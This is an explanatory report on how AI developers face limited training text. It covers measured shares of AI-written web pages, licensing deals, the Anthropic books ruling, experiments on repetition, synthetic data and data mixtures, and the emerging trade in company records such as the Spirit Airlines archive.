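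Two other studies sampled the web more widely. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language sites of every kind by the date when the Internet Archive first saved them, and classified about 35 per cent of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, drew 10,000 random English pages from each Common Crawl snapshot since January 2021. In July 2026, 10 per cent of all the pages showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did 35 per cent of those dated after ChatGPT's release. Pew notes that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, so the higher figure describes an unusual minority.

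Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made the largest count, in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and August 2026. They ran two detectors that work in different ways and treated any flagged page from before 2022 as a false positive, which let them measure the error rate on real web pages and subtract it separately for each language, page length and type of site. They estimate that 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a rate of 33 per cent among pages only in English and 17 per cent among pages with no English.

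| Count | Pages counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | new English articles | early 2026 | 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | new English websites | mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | all English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | pages only in English | August 2026 | 33% |
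| Visokay and colleagues | pages in all languages | August 2026 | 24% |

The estimates of 10 and 33 per cent for English pages are hard to reconcile, because both teams sampled Common Crawl and used the same detector, Open Pangram. Visokay and colleagues object that Pew reported the detector's raw output, but correcting for the detector's errors raises Pew's 10 per cent only to about 13 per cent. The correction assumes that the detector wrongly flags about 1 per cent of human-written pages, the share Pew's detector flagged before ChatGPT, and that it catches roughly 72 per cent of fully AI-written English text, as Visokay and colleagues' tests suggest. For the corrected estimate to reach 33 per cent, the detector would have to miss about seven AI pages in ten.

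Differences in the text each team analyzed probably explain much of the remaining gap. Pew gave the detector all the words on a page, which can include menus and footers, while Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text and dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters. The teams also set different thresholds for flagging a page. No one has yet run both methods on the same pages, so the share of AI text on English pages could be anywhere from a tenth to a third.

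Even if the AI-written share of new articles has levelled off, as Graphite found, the share of the whole web keeps rising if half of new articles are AI-written and they gradually replace older human ones. Visokay and colleagues found that the overall share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

People probably read less AI text than these counts suggest. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the sites linking to a domain. The AI share was 27.5 per cent among the lowest-ranked domains, such as small-business and personal sites, and 11.6 per cent among the highest-ranked. On .gov and .edu domains it was about 6 per cent. Graphite says that AI-written articles mostly do not appear in Google's results or ChatGPT's answers, but it has not measured how many people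 read them.

For a developer, the AI-written share of the text a crawler can collect matters more than the share of what people read, and site closures may be raising the crawler's share. If carefully edited publications are more likely than others to ban Common Crawl's crawler, AI-written text will make up a larger share of the pages left in the archive than of the web as a whole. A developer can filter out some of it, but the detectors that work best on English do poorly on other languages. Open Pangram caught only 36 per cent of the AI-written text in Visokay and colleagues' tests on languages other than English.

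### Why human-written text may have stopped growing

Common Crawl's snapshots cannot be used to confirm Epoch's assumption that the indexed web grows by at most 10 per cent a year, because the size of each snapshot depends on how much Common Crawl chooses to fetch. Visokay and colleagues report an average of 2.74 billion pages per snapshot, of which 1.59 billion had enough text to analyse.

On their figures, if the AI share rose by about 8 points in the year to August 2026, the share of pages without detectable AI text fell from about 84 to 76 per cent, or by roughly a tenth. The number of such pages would then have stayed about the same if the web grew by 10 per cent, the top of Epoch's range, and fallen by a tenth if the web did not grow. This calculation is too strict in treating a page that a person wrote and AI tidied up as lost. It also counts pages rather than tokens, and pages have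 been getting longer.

New AI text may add less than its volume suggests. Dolezal and colleagues found that sites classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than other sites. They found no significant sign that the web had become less accurate as the AI share grew.

### What formerly free text now costs

Some owners have closed their sites to most crawlers and sold access to one. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde all admitted OpenAI's crawlers while banning others. News Corp, which owns the first three, signed a licence with OpenAI in May 2024 that the Wall Street Journal reported was worth more than $250 million over five years. The Journal also reported that Amazon's 2025 licence for New York Times content was worth $20 million to $25 million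 a year. When the forum site Reddit filed to go public in 2024, it disclosed data licences worth $203 million in total, over two to three years.

These sums do not give a price per token of training text, because they also cover other uses. Amazon's licence, for example, lets it show summaries and excerpts of Times articles in products such as Alexa. Publishers are partly selling the right to display current news, and a developer cannot use an old copy of their archive as a substitute.

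Books give a clearer comparison because a court has considered how a developer obtained them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic over its use of their books. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that training on the books was fair use, the exception in American copyright law for certain unlicensed uses. He ruled that scanning a purchased book was also fair use, since the scan replaced the paper copy, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not.

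Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The settlement is a poor guide to the market price of training text, because it compensated authors for past copying and gave Anthropic no licence for future training. At 100,000 tokens a book, it works out to three cents a token. DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens would cost about a trillion dollars at that rate, which no developer could pay.

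If buying and scanning a second-hand book costs $10, which is a guess, its text costs a hundredth of a cent per token, 300 times less than in the settlement. At that price, ten million different books would supply a trillion tokens for $100 million. The ruling made buying and scanning look safer, though other courts don't have to follow it. Two days later, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in a similar case but wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because the resulting models could flood the market with competing work.

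### Old copies and new text

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb that its makers selected for educational value. More than 20 per cent of the tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that, by August 2025, no longer let Common Crawl fetch those pages. These bans apply only to future visits, so anyone can still train on the old versions, but a developer that relies on Common Crawl will not get corrections or new pages from those sites.

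This has not yet made the remaining text worse by the one measure the researchers tried. They scored samples of FineWeb with the model that had selected FineWeb-Edu, and the share of tokens scoring high enough for the educational subset rose from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent afterwards. The score does not reflect whether the text is current or human-written.

Public text has therefore become harder to access, and recent text contains more machine writing. Neither finding measures how much of the existing public text developers have already trained on. A developer with a full crawl from 2022 could already have most of the older web and still need to pay for this year's news.

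## Training experiments with a limited supply of text

A developer can try to get more out of the text it already has by training on the same pages several times, mixing a scarce collection into a plentiful one, having a model rewrite the pages, or choosing them more carefully. Researchers study these options by training many small models on a fixed amount of text.

### Repeating the same text

Much of this work responds to a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained models on fixed collections of text for different numbers of epochs. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2023 results. Repeated text was nearly as good as new text up to about four epochs. Further epochs helped noticeably until about the sixteenth, and the gains ended at around 40.

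Muennighoff and colleagues turned this into a formula for effective data, the amount of new text that would teach a model as much as the repeated text does. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, set the formula out. In slightly different notation, it is

D′ = U + U × k × (1 − e<sup>−m/k</sup>)

where U is the number of unique tokens, m is the number of repeats after the first epoch, and k is a constant fitted to the experiments. If k is 15, a value chosen here for illustration, three repeats count as 2.7 fresh copies of the text, 15 repeats as 9.5, and 39 repeats as 13.9. Further repeats could never bring the total above 15.

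The formula leaves out overfitting, in which a model that sees the same pages too often memorises them and gets worse at predicting new ones. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared repeated runs with models that had read the same text only once, and about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher error.

Chai and Xiong trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters on Common Crawl text, for one to 16 epochs and with 5 to 300 training tokens per parameter. They also trained each model size on various amounts of new text to find how much would give the same result as repeated text. If two epochs on a billion tokens work as well as one epoch on 1.9 billion, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a new one.

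In the second epoch, a repeated token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one, however much text there was per parameter. After that the value fell, fastest in models with little text per parameter. At five tokens per parameter, repeats were worth nothing on average by the eighth epoch, but at 300 they were still worth about 0.65 of a new token. Repeats dropped to half the value of new text after roughly 2.7 × (D/N)<sup>0.24</sup> epochs, where D/N is the number of training tokens per parameter. That is four or five epochs for a model with up to 20 tokens per parameter and about ten for one with 300.

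Model size matters only when the amount of text stays fixed. Given the same billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 epochs, and one with 2 billion after about four. When Chai and Xiong gave larger models proportionally more text, the best number stayed near four. One formula covers most of these results. The extra error from repetition, compared with training on the same quantity of fresh text, is about

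0.02 × z<sup>1.07</sup>, with z = (R − 1) × N/U,

where R is the number of epochs. The error is in bits per byte, a version of prediction error that does not depend on how software cuts text into tokens.

Four passes over the text at 20 training tokens per parameter give a z of 0.6 and an extra error of about 0.01 bits per byte, or roughly 0.03 on the per-token scale. Epoch's estimate of the effective stock also assumes four passes, over about 100 trillion good tokens. The estimate therefore looks reasonable if the formula still holds for a model at least ten thousand times larger than any that Chai and Xiong trained.

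Repeating text in training raises the error sooner for some sources than for others. In a test with small models, the error on computer code from GitHub was 0.16 bits per byte above its lowest point by the sixteenth epoch, whereas the error on books had not risen. The error rose more for more predictable sources. Company email contains signatures, templates and quoted replies, so it may behave more like code than like books, though Chai and Xiong did not test it. Replaying each portion of the text several times in a row, instead of once per epoch, also raised the error, by as much as 0.46 bits per byte.

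### Training differently on the same text

Chai and Xiong did not use the usual safeguards against overfitting. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) measured how much such safeguards can improve a model when the amount of text is fixed and computing is unlimited. They trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. The largest had seven parameters for every token, 140 times the compute-optimal ratio.

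With standard settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the models worse. The remedy was to increase weight decay. This setting shrinks every parameter a little at each training step, which discourages memorising. Developers commonly set it to 0.1, but the largest models did best at 3.2. With that change, the error kept falling as the models grew. The best single model performed as well as the standard method would have with 2.09 times as much text.

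Kim and colleagues gained more by training several models from different random starting points and averaging their predictions. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times the text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models. Using several models takes more computing power than using one, but a single model of 300 million parameters, trained partly on text generated by eight others, kept 83 per cent of the improvement.

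Kim and colleagues also tried the method on a specialised collection. They continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Eight such models together averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The comparison favours the smaller collection, because eight models were compared with one and because Kim and colleagues tuned their settings, while the 73-billion-token run used its designers' original ones. A single tuned model trained on 4 billion tokens scored 35.8 per cent, still well above the 30.6 per cent reached with the original settings.

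*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, by researchers at the University of Michigan and KAIST, a South Korean university, describes another safeguard. The researchers hid random tokens in each passage and trained the model to predict the next token from both the intact and the damaged copy. For a model of 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 million tokens, this lowered the error from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method has about the same effect as 1.3 times as much unique text. It also raised the model's score on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, from 45 to 55 per cent, but guessing gives 50, so the gain is weak evidence of better reading.

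Their results also bear on the value of new text. In the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, extra text lowers the error by the same amount whatever the size of the model. The Michigan and KAIST researchers found that larger models benefited more, and they proposed a formula that ties the two quantities together:

L = E + (A/N<sup>ρ</sup> + B/U<sup>ρ/(1+α)</sup>)<sup>α/ρ</sup>

The constant ρ sets how sharply a model goes from being limited by its size to being limited by its supply of text. The researchers fitted the formula to runs with 100 million to 300 million tokens and used it to predict runs with 400 million. The formula's typical error was 0.006, against 0.031 for the older one. For a very large model, the fitted formula predicts a loss of about 3.06 with 200 million unique tokens and 2.83 with 400 million. If the same pattern holds at full scale, a shortage of text affects the developers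 with the largest models most.

Another proposal is to use a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage instead of predicting from left to right. Ni and colleagues fitted a formula to more than 21,000 training runs and predicted that a diffusion model with 10 billion parameters could train on the same trillion tokens about 1,100 times before it got worse. Training this fairly small model would take about 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, two thirds of the limit that Anthropic gives for most of its 2026 models.

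The advantage of diffusion models may also come largely from weak safeguards against overfitting in the ordinary models they were compared with. The Michigan and KAIST researchers trained both kinds with 257 million parameters. At the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower error, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model was slightly ahead, at 3.42 against 3.48.

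### Different texts with the same meaning

A capable model may learn little from a second report of the same football match, even if it is worded differently from the first. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on 1,000 web documents in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*. They compared how a model's parameters would change after training on each document and after training on its Chinese, French or German translation. In weak models, the two changes were often no more alike than those from unrelated English documents. In stronger models they were much more alike, so a translation acted increasingly like a repeat of the original.

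The researchers then mapped about 190 million documents from FineWeb-Edu, using software that places texts of similar meaning close together. In samples of up to a million documents, the typical distance from a document to its nearest neighbour shrank at a steady rate as the sample grew, but in samples of more than 10 million it shrank much faster. Large collections therefore contain more near-repeats than a developer would expect from small samples.

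Kazdan and colleagues express the loss as an effective number of documents:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + s × (n − 1)/K)

Here n is the number of documents, K is the number of distinct meanings among them, and s measures, from 0 to 1, how similarly the model treats two versions of the same meaning. If 100 million documents contain 10 million distinct meanings, they count as 50 million documents for a model with an s of 0.1 and as 17 million for a stronger model with an s of 0.5.

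Nobody has yet shown this effect in a full training run. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognise meaning well, so they used exact repeats as a substitute, which they call a worst case. Their models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, and repeats hurt the larger ones more. If the effect carries over to full training runs, a developer with a strong model would gain little from another million hotel reviews and more from documents on subjects the web does not cover, such as many internal company files.

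### A small valuable collection inside a large one

A firm that wants a model to learn from its private records has few tokens to work with, but can mix them with an almost unlimited supply of web text. Sedova and colleagues, most of whom work at Apple, studied such mixtures in more than 2,000 training runs, using models with 101 million to 805 million parameters. In their main experiment they treated German as scarce, limiting it to between 50 million and a billion tokens, and mixed it with unlimited English. They repeated the experiment with mathematical pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

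The number of times a model sees the scarce text is

r = h × D<sub>total</sub> / D<sub>target</sub>

where h is the share of training given to the scarce text, D<sub>total</sub> is the length of the whole run and D<sub>target</sub> is the size of the scarce collection. A firm might have a billion tokens of private records and give them 1 per cent of a one-trillion-token run. That share comes to 10 billion tokens, so the model sees each record ten times.

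In the experiments, the best number of repeats rose with the length of the run and reached 15 to 20, far above the limit of four that developers had assumed. This is probably because the ordinary text keeps supplying new material, which limits memorising. For the firm's billion tokens, 15 to 20 repeats would mean a share of 1.5 to 2 per cent of the training text. The best share depends heavily on the length of the run. With 50 million German tokens, it was 9.5 per cent for the smallest model and 1.9 per cent for a model with 539 million parameters, which trained on about five times as much text. Both models trained on the German text about 20 times.

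Sedova and colleagues also produced a formula that recommends a share. Like Muennighoff and colleagues, they assumed that text loses value each time it is repeated. The formula is a rough guide. In the median case, following it would have wasted 26 per cent of the training tokens compared with the best possible mixture, while a formula that treated repeated tokens as new would have wasted 88 per cent.

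A developer can often enlarge the scarce collection by selecting documents less strictly. The Apple team ranked web documents by quality and compared training on the top 1 per cent (26 million tokens) with training on the top 10 per cent. After 30 billion tokens of training, the model trained on the broader selection had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the narrower one, which had been repeated too many times. A firm with a few thousand excellent documents may therefore do better to add several thousand decent ones than to repeat the excellent ones.

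If the Spirit Airlines archive holds the 35 billion tokens guessed earlier, showing it to a model 15 times would take up 1.6 per cent of a training run the size of DeepSeek's. Fifteen repeats is probably too many, since larger collections needed fewer in the experiments. Sedova and colleagues also judged success by how well a model predicted more text of the same kind. The same test on the airline's email would measure how well the model predicts airline email, not whether it can rebook a passenger. Repeating private messages also makes a model more likely to memorise them, which is a greater concern than memorising German web pages.

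### Text written by models

The best-known objection to training on AI-generated text is model collapse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before, and the output got worse with every generation. A model's output contains too few of the rare words and unusual facts in its training text, so the next model sees fewer of them, and mistakes build up.

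The usual reply is that developers can keep their human-written text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in the same year that collapse does not follow if developers add each generation's output to the original data instead of replacing that data. Kim and colleagues call that work the most optimistic on the subject because it suggests that training on a model's own output can sometimes help. They add that its comparisons did not hold the amount of data or computing equal, but their own test supports the main point. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens of web text, had it generate more text, and trained a new model of the same size on the mixture. The new model was better than the old one and matched the limit of 3.43 that they had projected for a single model of any size trained on the web text with strong weight decay.

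The researchers in that test knew which text people had written. Developers crawling today's web don't have that information, and the detectors described earlier miss much of the AI text in languages other than English. The risk of model collapse is therefore a reason to record where text came from and keep old crawls.

Developers now commonly use a milder form of synthetic data, in which a model rewrites real documents. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, measured how much of a training set should consist of such rewrites. They took web pages from FineWeb-Edu and versions that SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, had turned into tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. Their accounting includes the computing spent on rewriting:

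C = 6ND + 4N<sub>r</sub>SD

where N<sub>r</sub> is the size of the rewriting model and S is the rewritten share of the text. The cost is modest when the rewriter is much smaller than the model in training. For the researchers' largest model, with 22 billion parameters, it added less than 2 per cent.

The best share of rewritten text grew with the computing budget, from under 10 per cent in the smallest runs to 32 per cent in the largest. On a test covering 16 kinds of text, the 22-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.983 bits per byte with that share of rewrites and 1.061 without any. Another team had projected that paraphrases would stop helping above 7 billion parameters, but here they still helped at 22 billion.

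Part of the gain came from knowledge the rewriting model already had. When Roberts and colleagues trained only on rewrites, the error on code fell from 1.04 to 0.53, and they point out that the rewriting model, SmolLM2, had trained on better code than FineWeb-Edu contains. A developer who uses this method is indirectly using the data behind someone else's model, which offers little help to a leading laboratory that has no stronger model to use.

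A second experiment removed most of that advantage. The researchers trained a model on only 5 billion tokens of web text, going through it once, then had that model rewrite the same text for a new model of equal size. The only outside help was 1,000 rewritten documents that showed the first model what to do. With models of 3 billion parameters, repeating the original text alone made the error worse after three epochs, while mixing in rewrites beat the best run without them. Rewriting cannot add facts that the original lacks, so the gain must come mainly from presenting the same facts in more ways. On question answering, repeating the original text remained better until training used more computing than six epochs would require. Rewrites also helped less when the researchers started from DCLM, another filtered web collection.

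Kazdan and colleagues found a reason to be cautious about AI rewrites at larger scales. They mapped 44 million AI-rewritten documents, which began to crowd together at about a tenth of the collection size at which natural web text did. The rewrites had varied the wording more than the content.

Models can also write new exercises. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from mathematical web pages, combined concepts from different pages into new questions and had open models answer them. They then trained three Llama models further on up to 4.5 billion tokens of this material and measured accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. They also projected the results for much larger amounts.

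| Synthetic tokens | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 300 billion (projected) | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion (projected) | 83.1% | 82.6% |
| 4 trillion (projected) | 84.4% | 83.2% |

Qin and colleagues conclude from a projection that gains level off at around 300 billion tokens, almost 70 times the largest amount they tried. In the last two rows the smaller model overtakes the larger one, which is hard to believe and suggests that the projection extends too far to be trusted. In the measured results, invented exercises keep improving small models at mathematics up to several billion tokens.

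### Choosing text instead of adding it

Olmo 3 is a family of models whose makers, led by the Allen Institute for AI, published all of the training data. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they assembled 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text and pre-trained on at most 5.9 trillion. They chose the mixture by balancing sources within a fixed number of tokens and repeating the better documents more often.

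The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size after training on about a sixth as many tokens. It scored higher on a 2025 mathematics competition (78.1 per cent against 70.9) and lower on graduate-level science questions (57.5 per cent against 67.3). The gap in science could mean that careful selection makes up for missing text less well when a test depends on knowledge, though the two models differ in many other ways. Alibaba did not release its model as it was before post-training, so outsiders cannot separate the effect of the text from the effect of post-training.

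Ettinger and colleagues also found new public text in academic PDF files, a neglected format. They converted the files into plain text and obtained 22.3 million documents of more than 8,000 tokens each, 640 billion tokens in all. If the earlier guess is right, that is about 18 times as much text as the Spirit archive.

### New text compared with better use of the old

The Spirit archive is about a thousandth the size of DeepSeek's collection and would add almost nothing as bulk text for pre-training. In the Michigan and KAIST formula, the reducible part of a very large model's error is inversely proportional to the amount of unique text raised to the power 0.125, so the archive would cut that part by about a hundredth of a per cent. On Chai and Xiong's figures, a second pass over the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek already has would be worth at least 29 trillion new tokens, or about 800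 such archives, but it would double the computing. DeepSeek apparently chose to make only one pass, which suggests that it was shorter of computing than of text. A developer that adds company records to pre-training must therefore want them for their subject matter.

Most of these experiments are much smaller than the training runs of leading models. DeepSeek's larger model has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the largest model Kim and colleagues trained, and about 70 times as many as the largest in the rewriting study. Kim and colleagues found similar savings in text as they increased the amount eightfold, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. For the savings to apply to DeepSeek's collection, they would have to continue through a further 20,000-fold increase.

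The ratio of parameters to training text also differs. Strong weight decay and averaging helped models with several parameters per token, whereas DeepSeek's larger model was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. A leading developer could expect the full benefit only by building models far larger than its text would normally justify. Until then, the safer conclusions from the small experiments are that a second epoch does little harm and that better text selection helps.

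### Small collections in post-training

Repetition works differently in post-training, where buyers mostly use company records. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects. They kept the number of training steps at 51,200 and varied the number of different examples. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science, the model scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher after seeing 400 examples 128 times each than after seeing 51,200 examples once. They had chosen the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, to suit the single pass, so the comparison did not favour repetition.

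Much of the gain seems to have come from the model learning to finish its solutions within the length limit. It finished only 24 per cent of its attempts after one pass over the training data, compared with 89 per cent after 32 passes. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones, which suggests that the model was learning the form of a long solution more than its content.

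Too much repetition still harmed the other models the team tested. Qwen models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters did best after 8 and 16 passes and had lost much of their advantage by 128. Adding examples also helped when the number of passes stayed the same. On mathematics problems, 16 passes over 400 examples gave an average score of 26.1 per cent, and 16 passes over 1,600 gave 35.5 per cent. A buyer of work records might therefore need thousands of good examples rather than millions, though the experiment used problems with clear answers and included no office work.

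## Reports of developers buying company records

Only one purchase of company records is publicly documented in detail, because the seller was bankrupt and had to submit the terms to a court. Journalists have pieced together the rest of the trade from interviews with founders, brokers and advisers, many of whom profit from it.

### The Spirit Airlines archive

Spirit, an American low-cost airline, filed for bankruptcy in August 2025 and stopped flying in May 2026. Its advisers auctioned its internal records on 14 August. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reported that Google won with a bid of $10 million and planned to use the records to improve its products and AI models. The runner-up, Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers, agreed to pay $7.5 million if Google's purchase fell through.

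PPC Land (2026), a trade publication for advertisers, itemised the sale schedule from the court filings. The table gives some of the main entries.

| Records | Number | In the sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from 80,000 accounts, since 2018 | 100 million | yes |
| Microsoft Teams messages | 500 million | yes |
| Files in OneDrive and SharePoint | 38 million | yes |
| IT support tickets | 668,000 | yes |
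| Recorded changes to Spirit's software | 373,000 | yes |
| Employee records, since 1986 | 176,000 | yes |
| Payroll records | 3.4 million | yes |
| Booking records, without personal details | 190 million | yes |
| Customer profiles | 97.5 million | no |
| Customer-service chats | 15.8 million | no |
| Recorded customer calls | 30.9 million | no |

The sale also covered board presentations, litigation files, contracts with the negotiators' edits visible, and about 7 billion observations of competitors' fares. A developer building a customer-service agent would probably want the excluded calls and chats most, since each contains a passenger's problem and an employee's reply.

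If the emails and Teams messages hold 35 billion tokens, as guessed earlier, Google agreed to pay about 0.03 cents per token, roughly three times the guessed cost of scanning second-hand books. The true price of the text is lower, because the archive also contains millions of documents and Google gets the code and databases as well. But Google must also pay to have personal details removed.

The removal of personal details affected the auction. Citing a banker's court declaration, the aviation magazine Airways reported that Mercor had also offered $10 million, on the condition that it could remove those details with its own tools. Spirit's advisers preferred Google's offer, which left the removal to an outside contractor. Mercor's backup bid, which also used a contractor, was $2.5 million lower. The difference may be the contractor's fee, or Mercor may have feared that an outsider would remove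 too much. Experts raised this concern in Law360's *Spirit's Ch. 11 Sale Offers AI New Data, With Privacy Concerns*, saying that heavy removal could leave the buyer with data of doubtful use.

Spirit may not sell the same records to anyone else, whereas a broker could sell copies of an archive to several laboratories. PPC Land quotes Trent Krupp, a commenter on X, who thought Mercor should have outbid Google for that reason. He guessed that the archive was worth three to five times what Google paid.

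### What buyers look for

The size of an archive is a poor guide to its value. Nick Heiner, who builds practice environments for AI agents at Surge AI, told MIT Technology Review that one company's history on Slack, an office chat program, can be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars combined. According to Newsroom America, he said this depends on whether the conversations have variety and depth. Depth presumably means that people worked through problems in writing. A model could learn almost nothing from a very long channel full of automatic alerts and lunch plans.

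Records from several programs are worth more if they describe the same piece of work. The Chinese financial newspaper 科创板日报 gives an example in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026). An IT ticket describes an employee's problem logging in to a website. Engineers discuss the cause on Slack, an email records the solution, and GitHub, where programmers store code, holds the code change.

A ticket, chat, email and code change about the same software problem are much more valuable together than separately. The ticket describes the problem but not the solution, the chat may end before anyone solves it, and the email gives the solution without the reasoning. The code change resembles many others that AI developers can already copy from public projects. Together, the four records show the problem, the failed attempts and the repair in order, so a developer can give a model the same problem and compare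 its repair with the one that worked.

An airline's records could link up in the same way. One delayed flight might appear in the maintenance system as a missing part, in Teams as a discussion about which aircraft to use instead, and in the crew system as a changed schedule.

To preserve these links, whoever removes the names has to replace each one the same way everywhere. If a mechanic called Ana Ruiz becomes Employee 4127 in her emails, she must also be Employee 4127 in the repair log. The Spirit agreement requires the contractor to do this and calls it "referential integrity". PPC Land points out that the links that make the data useful also make it easier to identify people.

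Futurism's *Whale Fall* questions whether a company that went out of business is a good example for an AI to follow. This concern applies more to budgets and sales plans than to software repairs, because a firm can fix its software well and still run out of money. Developers could test this by comparing models trained on records from failed firms with models trained on records from surviving firms.

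### Start-ups and their brokers

Most known sellers are far smaller than Spirit. SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups shut down, launched a service called Asset Hub in April 2026 to sell their code, emails and chat archives. Shanna Johnson, chief executive of one of its clients, the captioning company cielo24, sold 13 years of Slack messages, project tickets and emails, according to a Forbes article that beSpacific reproduces in part. Keelan Miskell, who closed a cryptocurrency start-up this year, received about $25,000 for its code. He was still waiting for another payment, probably around $15,000, for files and messages stored in Google, Notion, Figma and Slack.

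SimpleClosure's figures are hard to reconcile. In the spring it told Forbes that it had processed nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered more than $1 million for founders, or a little over $10,000 a deal. That is at the bottom of the typical range of $10,000 to $100,000 that heise online's *Lucrative internal data* reports from the same Forbes article. By October, its Asset Hub had handled more than 150 deals, and the company expected to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year. If the 150 include the earlier hundred and the total reaches 200 by December, the second hundred deals would have to average about $90,000. Prices may have risen that fast, or the forecast may include a few large sales that SimpleClosure has yet to complete.

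Dori Yona, SimpleClosure's chief executive, said that 47 per cent of the company's deals now include a sale of code or data. The figure covers one firm's clients and includes start-ups that sold only code. A rival, Sunset, also has a fast-growing data sales business, but MIT Technology Review gave no comparable figure.

The largest total comes from Protege, a broker that helps companies judge whether they can sell their internal data. Financial News' *Is My Messenger Chat Training AI?* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Information, reports that Protege's transactions rose from $30 million in 2025 to at least $100 million in 2026. 科创板日报 instead compares the $100 million with the same period of 2025. If the $30 million covers all of 2025, growth was faster than a same-period comparison would suggest, because Protege passed $100 million by August 2026.

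The figure is the value of all the deals that Protege handled, so it does not show how much developers spent on office messages. It also comes from Protege's chief executive, Bobby Samuels, who benefits if companies believe that their files are valuable. His remark that laboratories have already copied the entire internet calls for the same caution.

Some buyers also approach companies that have not failed. Warmly, a start-up that makes AI agents, announced in late June that the software company HubSpot was acquiring it. Eight days later, Mercor emailed Warmly's chief executive, Maximus Greenwald. According to 科创板日报, Mercor offered up to $300,000 to buy or license Warmly's Slack messages, GitHub records, project plans, Google Drive files and transcripts of staff meetings. Greenwald turned down all four such offers he received. HubSpot said it had acquired Warmly for its staff and that the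 deal included no data.

The offer Greenwald turned down for Warmly's records was more than seven times what Miskell expected to receive in all. The two cases do not establish a market rate, since an offer of "up to" a sum can shrink once the buyer has seen the files. Buyers have also approached individuals. In Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, a reporter describes meeting a "data procurement worker" who wanted the notes.

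The Information spoke to about 20 founders, brokers and financial advisers, who described demand for emails that show how developers solve problems, chief financial officers' discussions of company earnings, and millions of hours of software demonstrations. Its sources said that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy this material through intermediaries and that most of the deals stay private. A founder who sells to a broker may therefore never learn which model was trained on the company's messages. Bloomberg has reported that SpaceX's AI unit is considering buying data from struggling start-ups.

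Nobody outside the trade can say how many archives a given laboratory holds, how much it has spent on them or whether it used them. The public cases are also a skewed sample, because they come from a bankruptcy court, founders willing to talk to reporters and brokers looking for customers. Buyers that found an archive useless have had no reason to announce it.

### The dispute over consent

The people who wrote the messages usually have no part in the sale, and the proceeds typically go to senior creditors and investors. Stenlund (2026) warns in the Swedish article *AI-bolag vill ha dina jobbmejl* that employees may not even be told of the risks. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, told MIT Technology Review that employers should get workers' express consent before selling their data, but that no US federal law bans such sales.

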